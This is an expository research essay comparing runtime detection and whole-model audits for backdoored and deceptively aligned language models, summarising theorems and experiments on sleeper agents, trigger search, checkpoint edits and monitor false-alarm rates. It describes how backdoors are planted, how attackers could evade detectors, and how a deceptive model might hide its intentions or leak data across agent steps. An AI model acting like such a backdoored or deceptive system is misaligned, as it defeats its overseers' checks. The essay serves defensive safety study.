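The comparison fails when an input has many right answers. Two good summaries of the same document will use different words, so a difference between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for at least one such task, mitigation is possible but detection is not.

The task uses digital signatures. Each training example reveals a valid signature that nobody can feasibly forge. An input at level k contains a proof that its maker had k different signatures, without revealing all of them. A correct answer is a proof of having at least k + √k signatures, with the square root rounded down. Ordinary inputs are at level k with probability 2<sup>-k</sup>, so high-level inputs, which are the hardest, almost never occur. Half of all inputs are encrypted so that a model can compute an encrypted answer without decrypting anything.

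Suppose the defender has collected 100 signatures and trains a model f that can prove it has up to 100. An attacker starts with an input at level 1 and feeds each of f's answers back to it as the next input. If f always gives the easiest right answer, the levels go 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 and so on. After 21 answers, the attacker has an input at level 97. Even the easiest right answer to that input would need 106 signatures, so f can't give one.

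The attacker then submits this input in encrypted form. The detector can't distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted input, so it has to flag both equally often. It also can't decrypt f's answer to check it. Gluch and Goldwasser show that the attacker needs only a fixed number of training examples, and that the detector fails even with any polynomial number of extra examples.

A mitigator can handle the attack. When an input arrives, the defender collects 20 more signatures and uses all 120 to answer it, which is enough for any input up to level 110. The attacker can't get anything above level 100 from f and has too few examples to make a harder input without f. The defender therefore answers correctly without knowing whether the input was an attack. In general, a defender who trained on K examples needs only about √K new ones.

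The new signatures help only because the attacker hasn't seen a model that uses them. If the defender had trained f with all 120 from the start, the attacker could have used f to reach a higher level.

The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including a way to compute on encrypted data. The task is highly artificial and f is honestly trained, so the result does not show that anyone can correct a backdoored language model.

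Runtime detection is not always the easiest goal for a defender. Christiano and colleagues chose to study it because undetectable backdoors rule out whole-model detection in some cases, and mitigation doesn't affect that comparison. Their game defines the right answer on every input as f's answer. Reading a longer output one bit at a time, as ARC suggests, keeps this definition, so a harmless change of wording would count as a disagreement. Someone using a language model usually needs a good reply, not the exact reply f would have given. A defender might be able to provide one even when it is infeasible to tell whether the model's own reply was bad.

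## What experiments show about runtime detectors and whole-model checks

The theorems concern the strongest attackers and defenders that the rules allow, but in experiments on language models, researchers plant backdoors by practical methods and test detectors that run in a reasonable time.

Many of the results are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each case a score, and the AUROC is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

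### Models with a known quirk

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to flag answers that a model had produced in an unusual way. They used a design by Mallen and colleagues to train Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two fairly small models with public weights, to answer in two ways depending on the character named in the prompt. If the character is Alice, the model should answer as well as it can, and if it is Bob, the model should follow a faulty rule of thumb. The questions covered arithmetic, capital cities, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

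Each detector learned what normal processing looks like from easy questions with Alice in the prompt. It then had to pick out the Bob prompts from a mixture of hard questions. This imitates an overseer who can check a model's answers only when the questions are easy.

In the original design, a detector could do well just by picking up the name "Alice" in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names absent from their training data. On Mistral, detection improved only on modular addition. On the other tasks it was no better, and often much worse, so some of the earlier success had probably come from recognizing the names.

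They tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. The simplest features were the model's activations. Others measured how much the answer would change if part of the network were different, or how far it shifted when the question was rephrased. The standard scoring rule was the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D<sup>2</sup> = (a − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>-1</sup> (a − μ)

Here a is the list of activations on the new input, μ is their average over the trusted inputs, and Σ records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. Suppose one activation usually differs from its average by about 1 and another, unrelated to it, by about 10. A difference of 5 from the average adds 25 to D<sup>2</sup> in the first activation but only 0.25 in the second.

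Some detectors used only the trusted examples. Others also used the whole batch of unlabelled test questions, and these did somewhat better. The best batch method looked for directions in which the new activations varied more than the trusted ones. Its average AUROC across tasks was 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama.

No detector worked on every model and task. Arithmetic was generally the easiest subject. On Llama's other tasks, the average AUROC was always below 0.8 and often close to 0.5. Some of these failures had causes other than weak detectors. Llama never learned to treat Bob differently on some tasks, so there was nothing to detect. On the population task, the correct answers shifted from all "true" on easy questions to all "false" on hard ones, so even Alice's prompts looked unfamiliar to the detectors. Neither explanation applies to the sentiment task, where Llama learned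 the quirk but the detectors still did badly.

Changing the detector helped little, because a task that was hard for one was usually hard for the others. For example, the Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those from a rule that measures how isolated an input is from its nearest trusted neighbours. Detection worked best where a flat boundary could separate Alice's activations from Bob's.

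Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. On Mistral, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.964 where they disagree, so it was responding to more than wrong answers, as mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to. But it may have been responding to the type of character in the prompt instead of the rule the model was following. In the backdoor game, the questions where Alice and Bob agree wouldn't count as triggers.

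Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests.

### Tracing an answer back to trusted examples

An attacker who expects the defender to look at activations can try to make them look normal on triggered inputs. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, cite several demonstrations of this. They therefore look for a different signal, which a defender could use alongside activations. Their method tests how well a small set of trusted examples can account for the model's answer:

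1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by taking small random steps from its weights, staying nearby and keeping the errors on the trusted examples low.
2. Run each copy on the trusted examples and record how large its errors are.
3. Run each copy on the new input, treating the original model's answer as correct.
4. Flag the input if its errors don't rise and fall with those on the trusted examples.

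Suppose a model labels a photograph "aeroplane", and a copy of the model is worse at recognising aeroplanes in trusted photographs. The copy should also be less sure about this photograph if the original model relied on the wings and tail, but it should be about as sure as the original if the label came from a checkerboard pattern that serves as a trigger.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also explain why backdoors should stand out. A backdoor that relied on the same weights as ordinary answers would tend to disturb those answers, and ordinary tests would probably reveal it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore depend mainly on changes to the weights that barely affect ordinary behaviour. Errors on triggered inputs would then be largely unrelated to errors on trusted ones. They support this with a proof that uses simplifying approximations and with an experiment on a toy model.

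Like the Boltzmann strategy, this method draws random functions close to the delivered one. It compares how errors change from one copy to the next, whereas the Boltzmann strategy compares the answers themselves. Christiano and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this method.

On BackdoorBench, a standard set of tests for image classifiers, the method's average "defense effectiveness rating" was 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This rating rises when a defence stops more attacks and falls when it makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. On language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, including in models whose makers had disguised the activations well enough to defeat other detectors.

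These results are much better than those of Johnston and colleagues, but the models and anomalies were different. An attacker who knew about this method could also try to train a model to evade it.

The method could also raise false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report preliminary evidence that it also detects inputs unlike those the model was trained on. That is useful for finding anything unusual, but an honest loan application of an unfamiliar kind might set off the alarm too. In ARC's diamond example, a new defence that keeps the diamond safe could cause the same problem.

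### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. A team including some of the same researchers then used probes to detect when the models were about to misbehave. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, usually measuring how far they lie along one direction. The team built its direction from six questions and did not need examples of the trigger.

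Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on their quirky models, finding the direction from common misconceptions and correct statements. It worked much less well than Anthropic's probe did on sleeper agents. The quirky models were following faulty rules of thumb rather than acting deceptively, so the same kind of probe may not work for both kinds of model.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested in *Ghost Hunt* whether Anthropic's six questions could help switch backdoors off. They pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion parameters, along the direction that the questions gave. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

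The experiment shows that someone with a working probe may still have no way to repair the model. It does not show that the probe fails to detect triggers, since a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without controlling it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that such a push does to a model's written answers.

### Inspecting a checkpoint without the original

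In November 2026, Microsoft researchers tested whether an inspector could recognise checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that they had edited to plant a backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports results for 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. The inspector never had the original weights for comparison.

The researchers first asked two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit every checkpoint, one at a time. In each audit, which lasted up to two hours, the auditor could examine the weights and run the model but received no hints about the trigger or where to look.

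| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits than Opus and raised only one false alarm, but it never judged a checkpoint clean. Opus did, but it wrongly cleared 47 of the edited checkpoints (41%), so neither auditor could serve as a certifier.

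The researchers then built an automatic detector from five statistics calculated from the weights. Two came from studying how the language models had spotted the edits, and three came from the researchers' knowledge of how the edits work. They fitted a simple classifier to 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

| Statistics used | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
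|---|---|---|
| Two from the audits | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
| Three from knowledge of the edits | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| All five | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

The detector needs no reference model, but it does rely on knowledge of the edits. Without the statistics based on that knowledge, it flagged nearly a third of the clean checkpoints. It also learned from examples of the same kind of edit it was tested on. All 114 edited checkpoints came from three base models, and most were variants made with different settings, so an edited checkpoint in the test probably had close variants in the training set. The researchers say that tests on other kinds of edit would help show how widely the results apply.

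### One edited checkpoint in a thousand

About half the checkpoints in the test had a backdoor, but backdoors are presumably much rarer among the models that people download. Let q be the share of checkpoints with an edit, T the share of edited checkpoints that the detector flags, and F the share of clean ones that it flags. The share of flagged checkpoints that really have an edit is then

qT / ( qT + (1 − q)F )

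Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 has an edit (q = 0.001). If the check flags 91.4% of edited checkpoints (T) and 9.7% of unedited ones (F), only about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct.

Harabor and colleagues note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has altered them so they no longer refuse requests. If nine of these had a backdoor of the kind Microsoft studied, the detector would flag about eight of them and about 870 of the others. There could be even more false alarms, because abliteration itself changes a model's weights.

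The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test included only 31 clean checkpoints. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 26%. Even at 2%, only about 4% of flagged checkpoints would have an edit. For half of the flagged checkpoints to have an edit, the detector would have to flag no more than about one clean checkpoint in 1,100. Showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,300 clean checkpoints with no false alarms.

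The language models raised fewer false alarms. At the rates in the test, about 7% of the checkpoints Astra flagged and about 3% of those Opus flagged would have an edit. But each figure depends on just one or two false alarms.

A scan can still be useful as a first step. If a checkpoint passes Microsoft's detector, the chance that it has an edit falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500. The owner can then look more closely at just the checkpoints that fail, which is much less work than examining every one.

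*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, as saying that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the original's, and that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas Microsoft says the backdoor edits tend to make large changes in a few places.

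Shone and Dunlap (2026) also used a reference model in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the fine-tuned model.

Comparing a model with its original reveals only later changes. If Snoogle trained the original and put a backdoor in it, an exact copy would pass. *Lazare, veni foras* makes a similar point about digital signatures, which show who signed a model and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it was safe when it was signed.

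### Looking for the trigger

An inspector can also search for an input that sets off the backdoor. To test such searches, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their defender has the weights but no training data or clean reference model. The defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as no longer refusing harmful requests.

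Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that the defender has to know this. Many language models will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". This may work much like a backdoor inside the model, but nobody minds it. A defender who looked for every phrase that changes a model's behaviour would find an enormous number of harmless ones. Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball example shows the same problem for image classifiers.

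In the simplest search, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens (words or parts of words). They attached each entry to about 150 prompts and ranked the entries by how often each one produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

A real defender would not know which trigger to add to the list. If the trigger were a single token, the defender could try the model's whole vocabulary, but that would not cover long phrases, writing styles or conversation topics. The defender might also not know where in the prompt to put each candidate, whereas these tests used the position from the model's training.

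In some models, the search failed because too many strings worked. With one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens made the model call a harmful message safe. In another version, trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the real trigger ranked 345th. Algorithms that gradually adjust a string to produce the unwanted behaviour never recovered a planted trigger, but found other strings that worked. Hughes and colleagues had more success with a score that also measures how much a token disturbs the model's use of the weights involved in refusal. It recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

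An inspector who only wants to know whether to trust a model may not need the exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious if so many different strings can make it misbehave. But they attribute this side effect to their crude training methods, and a careful attacker would try to avoid it.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need the trigger to be on a list. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training, so the scanner prompts the model to reveal such examples. It then uses them to look for strings that produce distinctive patterns in the model's outputs and in its attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words. According to Hughes and colleagues, the method assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and doesn't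 extend to triggers that are scattered or change position.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They started from the harmful action, found changes to the activations that made the model take it, and tried to interpret those changes as descriptions of the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

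### Learning the rule from observed triggers

A defender who has already seen some triggers is in a better position, because they can try to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs and use it to judge each new input. In October 2026, Kaneko proved that this is feasible whenever an attacker planted the rule only through the labels of poisoned training examples.

The proof treats the attacker's training method as a way to learn the rule. Suppose it takes m labelled examples and produces a model that misbehaves on nearly all triggers and hardly any other inputs. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same method to produce a second backdoored model, then test any input by checking whether that model misbehaves on it. If the method misses at most a share a of triggers and misfires on at most a share b of other inputs, the defender's test is wrong on at most

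a · P(trigger) + b · P(not a trigger) ≤ max(a, b)

of all inputs. The defender therefore needs no more examples than the attacker did. If no feasible method can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it in this way either.

Kaneko's experiments with lists of numbers fit this pattern. Whether a list is a trigger depends on a single secret position in the learnable rule and on a secret weighted sum in the hard rule. The table gives the accuracy of both sides for Gemma-2-9B, one of the four models. Half the test lists were triggers, so guessing gives 50%.

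| Triggers in the training data | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable rule, attacker | 52% | 62% | 83% | 94% |
| Learnable rule, defender | 50% | 59% | 79% | 93% |
| Hard rule, attacker | 50% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Hard rule, defender | 51% | 50% | 52% | 50% |

The other three models gave similar results. The lists were too short for the hard rule to be cryptographically secure, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training couldn't learn it.

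Kaneko also tested three backdoors from earlier research. One responds to a sentence structure (attackers averaged 86% accuracy and defenders 84%), one to a writing style (79% and 80%) and one to a statistical pattern in word choice (90% and 88%). The designers had made these backdoors hard to spot, but this gave the attacker little advantage once the defender had labelled examples.

The theorem assumes that the defender has a representative set of known triggers. Kaneko suggests that the defender could find triggers by trying to make the model misbehave or by investigating incidents. If the attacker uses triggers rarely or disguises them, the main difficulty may be collecting enough of them.

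Kaneko measured this difficulty in another experiment, using a backdoor that responded only when a prompt contained all of k secret strings. A program called Piccolo proposed likely triggers, and Kaneko labelled each one by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as giving the defender correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo also needed the exact response that the attacker wanted, so the defender already had some information about the backdoor.

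A defender can't use Kaneko's theorem to determine whether a model has a backdoor. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights, as in Microsoft's experiments and the cryptographic constructions.

### Why the scores cannot be compared

The experiments differ both in what the defender has to judge and in what the defender already knows:

| Experiment | What the defender judges | What the defender has, besides the model | Result |
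|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | Inputs | Trusted examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs | AUROC of 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Inputs | A small set of trusted examples | AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models |
| *Lazare, veni foras* | Checkpoints | Examples of similar edits and knowledge of how they work | 91% of edited and 10% of clean checkpoints flagged |
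| Hughes and colleagues | Possible triggers | The behaviour to look for and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
| Kaneko | Inputs | 10,000 known triggers, plus other labelled inputs | 85–93% accuracy on the learnable rule |

Microsoft's detector and Lyons Keenan and colleagues' runtime detector both have an AUROC of about 0.98 on language models, but the scores measure different things. Microsoft's score measures how well its detector ranks checkpoints, while the runtime detector's score measures how well it ranks inputs to a model that already has a backdoor. The runtime score doesn't measure how many alarms the detector would raise on a clean model.

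The AUROC also doesn't determine how many false alarms a user will get. Suppose the scores of triggered and ordinary inputs follow two bell curves of the same width, with an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that caught 90% of triggers would then flag about 5% of ordinary inputs. If it were limited to one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary inputs, it would catch about 43% of triggers. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the actual figures could be better or worse.

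How a backdoor is planted also affects how easily whole-model detectors find it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested detectors that do well on standard benchmarks and found that backdoors were significantly harder to detect when training on the poisoned data was either gentler or more aggressive than usual. A high benchmark score may therefore partly reflect the training settings the benchmark's designers chose.

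A fairer comparison would test both kinds of detector on the same backdoored and clean models and give them the same information about the attack. Estimating expected harm from the results would also require knowing how often attackers tamper with models and how often triggers reach the models in use. The figure of one checkpoint in 1,000 is only an illustration.

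## Whether the theory favours monitoring inputs over auditing models

A developer can look for hidden behaviour by monitoring, which means running a detector on every input, or by auditing, which means examining the whole model before anyone uses it. ARC reasons from the theorems towards monitoring. It may be infeasible to find out whether a model is deceptively aligned, but the developer can check each input as it arrives and respond if it is a trigger. Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

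1. In the worst case, no efficient inspection of a model can rule out a backdoor.
2. Hidden behaviour does harm only when an input activates it.
3. Given that input, a defender can detect that it is a trigger.
4. A detector that reads the mechanism also works on models that nobody tampered with.
5. The flag comes in time, and the false alarms are bearable.

The conclusion is that researchers should put effort into mechanistic anomaly detection before they attempt full audits.

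### Inspection in the worst case

The first premise has good support. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for certain simple networks. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a version for a different sort of backdoor, and their result holds even if the inspector has unlimited computing power.

However, trained models may not resemble these worst cases. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that the 2022 proof needs weights drawn from a known distribution, whereas a pre-trained model has fixed weights whose distribution nobody can write down. The 2022 proof therefore doesn't show that inspecting such a model is infeasible, though it may still be hard. Kaneko showed that if an attacker can plant a rule only through training labels, a defender with enough labelled examples can learn the rule too.

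Monitoring and auditing both fail if safety work has to prepare for the worst case, as one might argue it should because a deceptive system might hide its intentions better than any human attacker could. Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no feasible runtime detector works for all polynomial-size circuits, and ARC lists both tasks as infeasible under worst-case assumptions. ARC then suggests that runtime detection might still succeed by comparing the model with a similar but more "normal" one, or by using information about how the model was trained. An auditor could use training records too. If we judge monitoring by what might work on realistic models, we have to judge auditing the same way.

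Monitoring keeps one advantage over auditing under any standard, because the monitor has access to the input and can ignore it if it doesn't help. The theorems don't establish how much access to the input helps with a trained network.

An audit can also be useful without proving anything, as when GPT-6 Astra recognised 83 of Microsoft's 114 edited checkpoints.

### Harm without a single trigger

The second premise is true by definition in the backdoor game, where the backdoored function f\* can do harm only by giving a different answer from the original function f. It also holds for the loan classifier, since the bank can't make a bad loan until someone submits a file.

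The theory fits AI agents less well. At each step of a task, an agent's model receives everything so far, including instructions, documents and the results of earlier actions. One part of a trigger might be in a document and another in an error message hours later, so a detector that reads only the latest message would miss the trigger. The developer can fix this by giving the detector the whole context, since that is the model's input.

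Harm can also build up over several actions. An agent might copy a password into a log file in one step and make the log public in another, and an honest agent might have done either by mistake. A detector that judges each action by its result could pass both. A mechanistic detector might do better, because it could flag the step where the agent's reasons changed, even if the action looked innocent.

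Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer a thousand times might get a harmful one the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues criticise current safety evaluations for looking only at which inputs lead to harmful outputs and ignoring this randomness. We can still say that the input determines the output if we count the random numbers as part of the input, but the detector then has to check every answer, even for a prompt it has passed before.

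The argument also assumes that every copy of the model runs with a detector. If a developer publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, other people can run the model without one. An audit before release is then one of the few checks the developer can still make.

### Triggers that are not random

In the backdoor game, a referee draws the trigger at random. ARC says that in deceptive alignment, the trigger would depend on the model's careful reasoning about whether it was still in training. ARC suspects that its relearning strategy exploits this flaw in the analogy, because the strategy relies on small samples that are unlikely to include inputs where f and f\* disagree.

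The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the trigger being random. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10<sup>-6</sup>, the voting strategy may miss about 2% of random triggers. Nearly all of the missed triggers are files that relearning often gets wrong even with correct labels, and such files could make up as much as 2% of all ordinary files.

A random trigger would be among the inputs the detector misses at most one time in 50. But a backdoor needs to affect only one file in a million, so the set of missed inputs could be 20,000 times as large as the backdoor needs. If the class contains a suitable function, the detector could miss all of a model's triggers without contradicting the theorem.

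A deceptive model's triggers could overlap with the inputs on which relearning goes wrong far more than chance would suggest, even though nobody would have put them there on purpose. Relearning tends to go wrong on inputs unlike most of its examples, and training is least likely to remove hidden behaviour on inputs unlike most of the training data.

Triggers may not be rare after deployment, either. The disagreement rate limits how often they occur in the distribution D, which in deceptive alignment is the training distribution. If dates later than any in the training data activated the backdoor, every input that mentioned the current date might be a trigger. The theorem would no longer limit false alarms, because it covers only inputs drawn from D. A detector that flagged everything would at least alert the developer to a change, but the cause might be the model or just the date.

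Defence can still be possible when the attacker chooses the input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies attackers who can choose specific inputs but not the distribution of ordinary ones, and finds a defence for every task with bounded VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues' attacker can choose the distribution but not the trigger. The 2024 paper therefore treats the two definitions as incomparable, and its result doesn't establish the third premise. But it suggests that another restriction on the attacker might replace the random trigger.

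Computing power is a separate obstacle, but Paul Christiano gave a reason for optimism in the discussion of ARC's 2022 article on mechanistic anomaly detection. He knew of no computation that could produce the same answer by two clearly different mechanisms without there being a fast way to tell which one was responsible.

One of his examples is a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then x<sup>n</sup> and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. Some rare composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass this test for every x. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A small change to the test detects them. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1. But 67<sup>2</sup> is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime.

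Christiano asked for counterexamples to his principle and considered obfuscation as a candidate. Suppose a program outputs 1 when either A or B is true, and someone obfuscates it. There is still a fast test that undoes the obfuscation and checks A and B, but it is hard to find from the obfuscated program alone. So even if Christiano's principle holds, the developer may have no feasible way to find the detector that the third premise requires.

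### Models that nobody tampered with

Relearning a deceptive model might only produce another one, and ARC has the same worry about other methods that replace a model with a more "normal" one. Such methods often favour deep, general strategies. Pursuing a goal by whatever means work is one, so these methods might favour a deceptive model over a cooperative one.

ARC is therefore more hopeful about mechanistic defences, although decision trees are the only natural class for which Christiano and colleagues proved that such a defence works.

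Commenters on ARC's 2022 article doubted that the approach would carry over to deceptive models, even if researchers could find good explanations. Vikrant Varma objected that a deceptive model might reason about deception throughout its training. That reasoning would be part of the normal explanation of its behaviour, so the detector would detect nothing new when the model acted on it.

Christiano replied that the detector also considers partial explanations. Suppose the model decides on every input whether to tell the truth or betray its developers, and in training it always decides to tell the truth. A partial explanation could replace this decision with a fixed "tell the truth" and still account for the training behaviour. This explanation would fail on an input where the model decided to lie, so the detector would flag that input.

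The reply works only if the decision can be separated from the rest of the computation. If the same parts of the network also contribute to normal behaviour, replacing the decision might break the explanation of that behaviour. Christiano said nobody could settle such questions until there was a satisfactory definition of an explanation.

Another commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that people often want AI to do things for unusual reasons. A new cancer drug can't cure patients "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured them before. Christiano answered that the patient may be healthy for a new reason, but should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the camera is filming a healthy person. The developer therefore has to choose carefully which step should have a normal explanation. Christiano was less confident in ARC's method for handling this than in the overall research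 direction.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from models with planted behaviour. Lyons Keenan and colleagues reported AUROCs of at least 0.98 for backdoors in language models, but Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked on all their models and tasks. Researchers could test the fourth premise more directly by looking for different mechanisms that ordinary training produces.

ARC suggested several such tests in 2022. For example, a character in a story might answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the information, or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know the answer. A detector given only examples of the first kind of mistake should flag the second. Nobody planted this difference, so success would be better evidence that a detector could recognise undesigned mechanisms.

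### How many alarms are false

The proof of the voting theorem limits false alarms as well as misses. Each vote uses m − 1 files, with m just above 1/(5ε), and the bank wrongly flags at most this share of ordinary files:

2d/m < 10dε

For d = 1,000 and ε = 10<sup>-6</sup>, this limit is 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million files. The limit also applies to the backdoored function, because it belongs to the same class. But f and f\* disagree on at most one in a million ordinary files. If nobody sends triggers on purpose, the theorem allows up to 10,000 false alarms for each natural trigger.

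A smaller ε would reduce the number of false alarms but not this ratio, because

10dε / ε = 10d

The ratio gets worse as models grow. With a VC dimension of a billion, it would be ten billion to one.

These figures are upper limits, and a real detector might raise far fewer false alarms. In the class where each classifier approves one of 1,024 files, the formula gives a limit of about 2% of honest files flagged, but the bank's simple rule flags only about 0.1%.

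Some classes force the bank to accept a high ratio. In the attack that Christiano and colleagues use to show the bank's limits, each of 999 rare files turns up once in a million, and Snoogle has changed the answer to one of them. The bank can't tell which, so it has to flag all 999 to be sure of catching the trigger. This produces about 999 alarms per million files, and only about one of them is real. The unavoidable ratio here is close to d, which is within about a factor of ten of the theorem's upper limit.

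The ratio changes if an attacker sends triggers on purpose, as Snoogle's profile-cleaning service does. The table assumes the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary files and catches 98% of triggers.

| Triggers per million files | Triggers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural triggers only) | about 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
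| 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,900 | 50% |

A bank under heavy attack can therefore act on its alarms much more confidently than a developer waiting for a rare natural trigger. But the 98% figure comes from a theorem about random triggers, and an attacker who could test files against the detector might evade it much more often than a random trigger would.

Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. Angell and colleagues note that users may query language models billions of times a day. If a detector flagged 1% of a billion inputs a day and a person spent five minutes on each, the reviews would require more than 100,000 full-time workers. The developer could instead have a weaker but more trusted model answer the flagged inputs, and users might hardly notice.

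Long tasks are harder to monitor. If each step of an agent's 500-step task has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, fewer than one such task in 100 will finish without one.

Monitoring also requires people to recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out to them. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that even optimists typically expect monitoring to break down once people can't do this. People might then have to rely on AI advisers without being able to tell a real warning from a false alarm.

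### One answer or a lifetime of answers

If a detector catches a model acting against its developers, ARC suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the input that triggered the behaviour. ARC says this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe and people may be unable to judge what the model should have done on the flagged input. The detector also has to finish before the model acts, so a method that retrains a large model thousands of times for each input would be far too slow.

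The theorem's guarantee covers one trigger at a time, whereas a developer wants to know what will happen over the model's whole period of use. Suppose each trigger has an independent 2% chance of getting past the detector. The chance that at least one of k triggers gets through is

1 − 0.98<sup>k</sup>

At a 2% miss rate, the chance of at least one miss passes 50% at 35 triggers and reaches 87% at 100. A bank can tolerate two bad loans in 100, but a developer can't accept the same rate if one action could do irreparable harm. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 random triggers would require a miss rate of about one in 100,000. The theorem guarantees this for d = 1,000 only if ε is at most 5 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, which is 2,000 times smaller than before.

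The developer may be in a better position than this calculation suggests, because one confirmed trigger proves that the model has a backdoor. If the developer withdraws the model at the first real alarm, the main danger is the 2% chance that the monitor misses the first trigger. But the developer has to recognise that alarm as real. If it comes with 10,000 false alarms, withdrawing the model after every alarm is impractical, and investigating them all may take too long.

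Certification would cover the model's whole lifetime, but ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that there may be too many possible inputs to find every one that leads to catastrophe.

ARC currently plans to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe on an input drawn from a given distribution. This approach lies between certifying the model and checking each input. If the probability were 10<sup>-18</sup> per input, a model that handled a billion such inputs a day for ten years would have about a 1 in 270,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in that time.

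The estimate would cover only inputs from that distribution, so ARC would search for the distribution on which the model was most likely to cause a catastrophe, while training the model to make that less likely. The plan also needs another system to judge which outputs are catastrophic, and a model smarter than that system might fool it.

ARC has therefore partly returned to assessing the whole model. Its estimate would not require anyone to find a trigger, or even to see the model misbehave.

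### What audits do better

An audit happens once, before the model can do any harm, so it can take much longer than a check on each input. A false alarm is easier to deal with, since it means re-examining one model. An audit can also prevent an irreversible action that a monitor would have to catch in progress.

Researchers can measure how well audits work without proving anything about them. Anthropic built a model for an "auditing game", in which investigators look for a problem that researchers deliberately trained into the model. Anthropic has released an open-source version that other groups can use to compare their methods.

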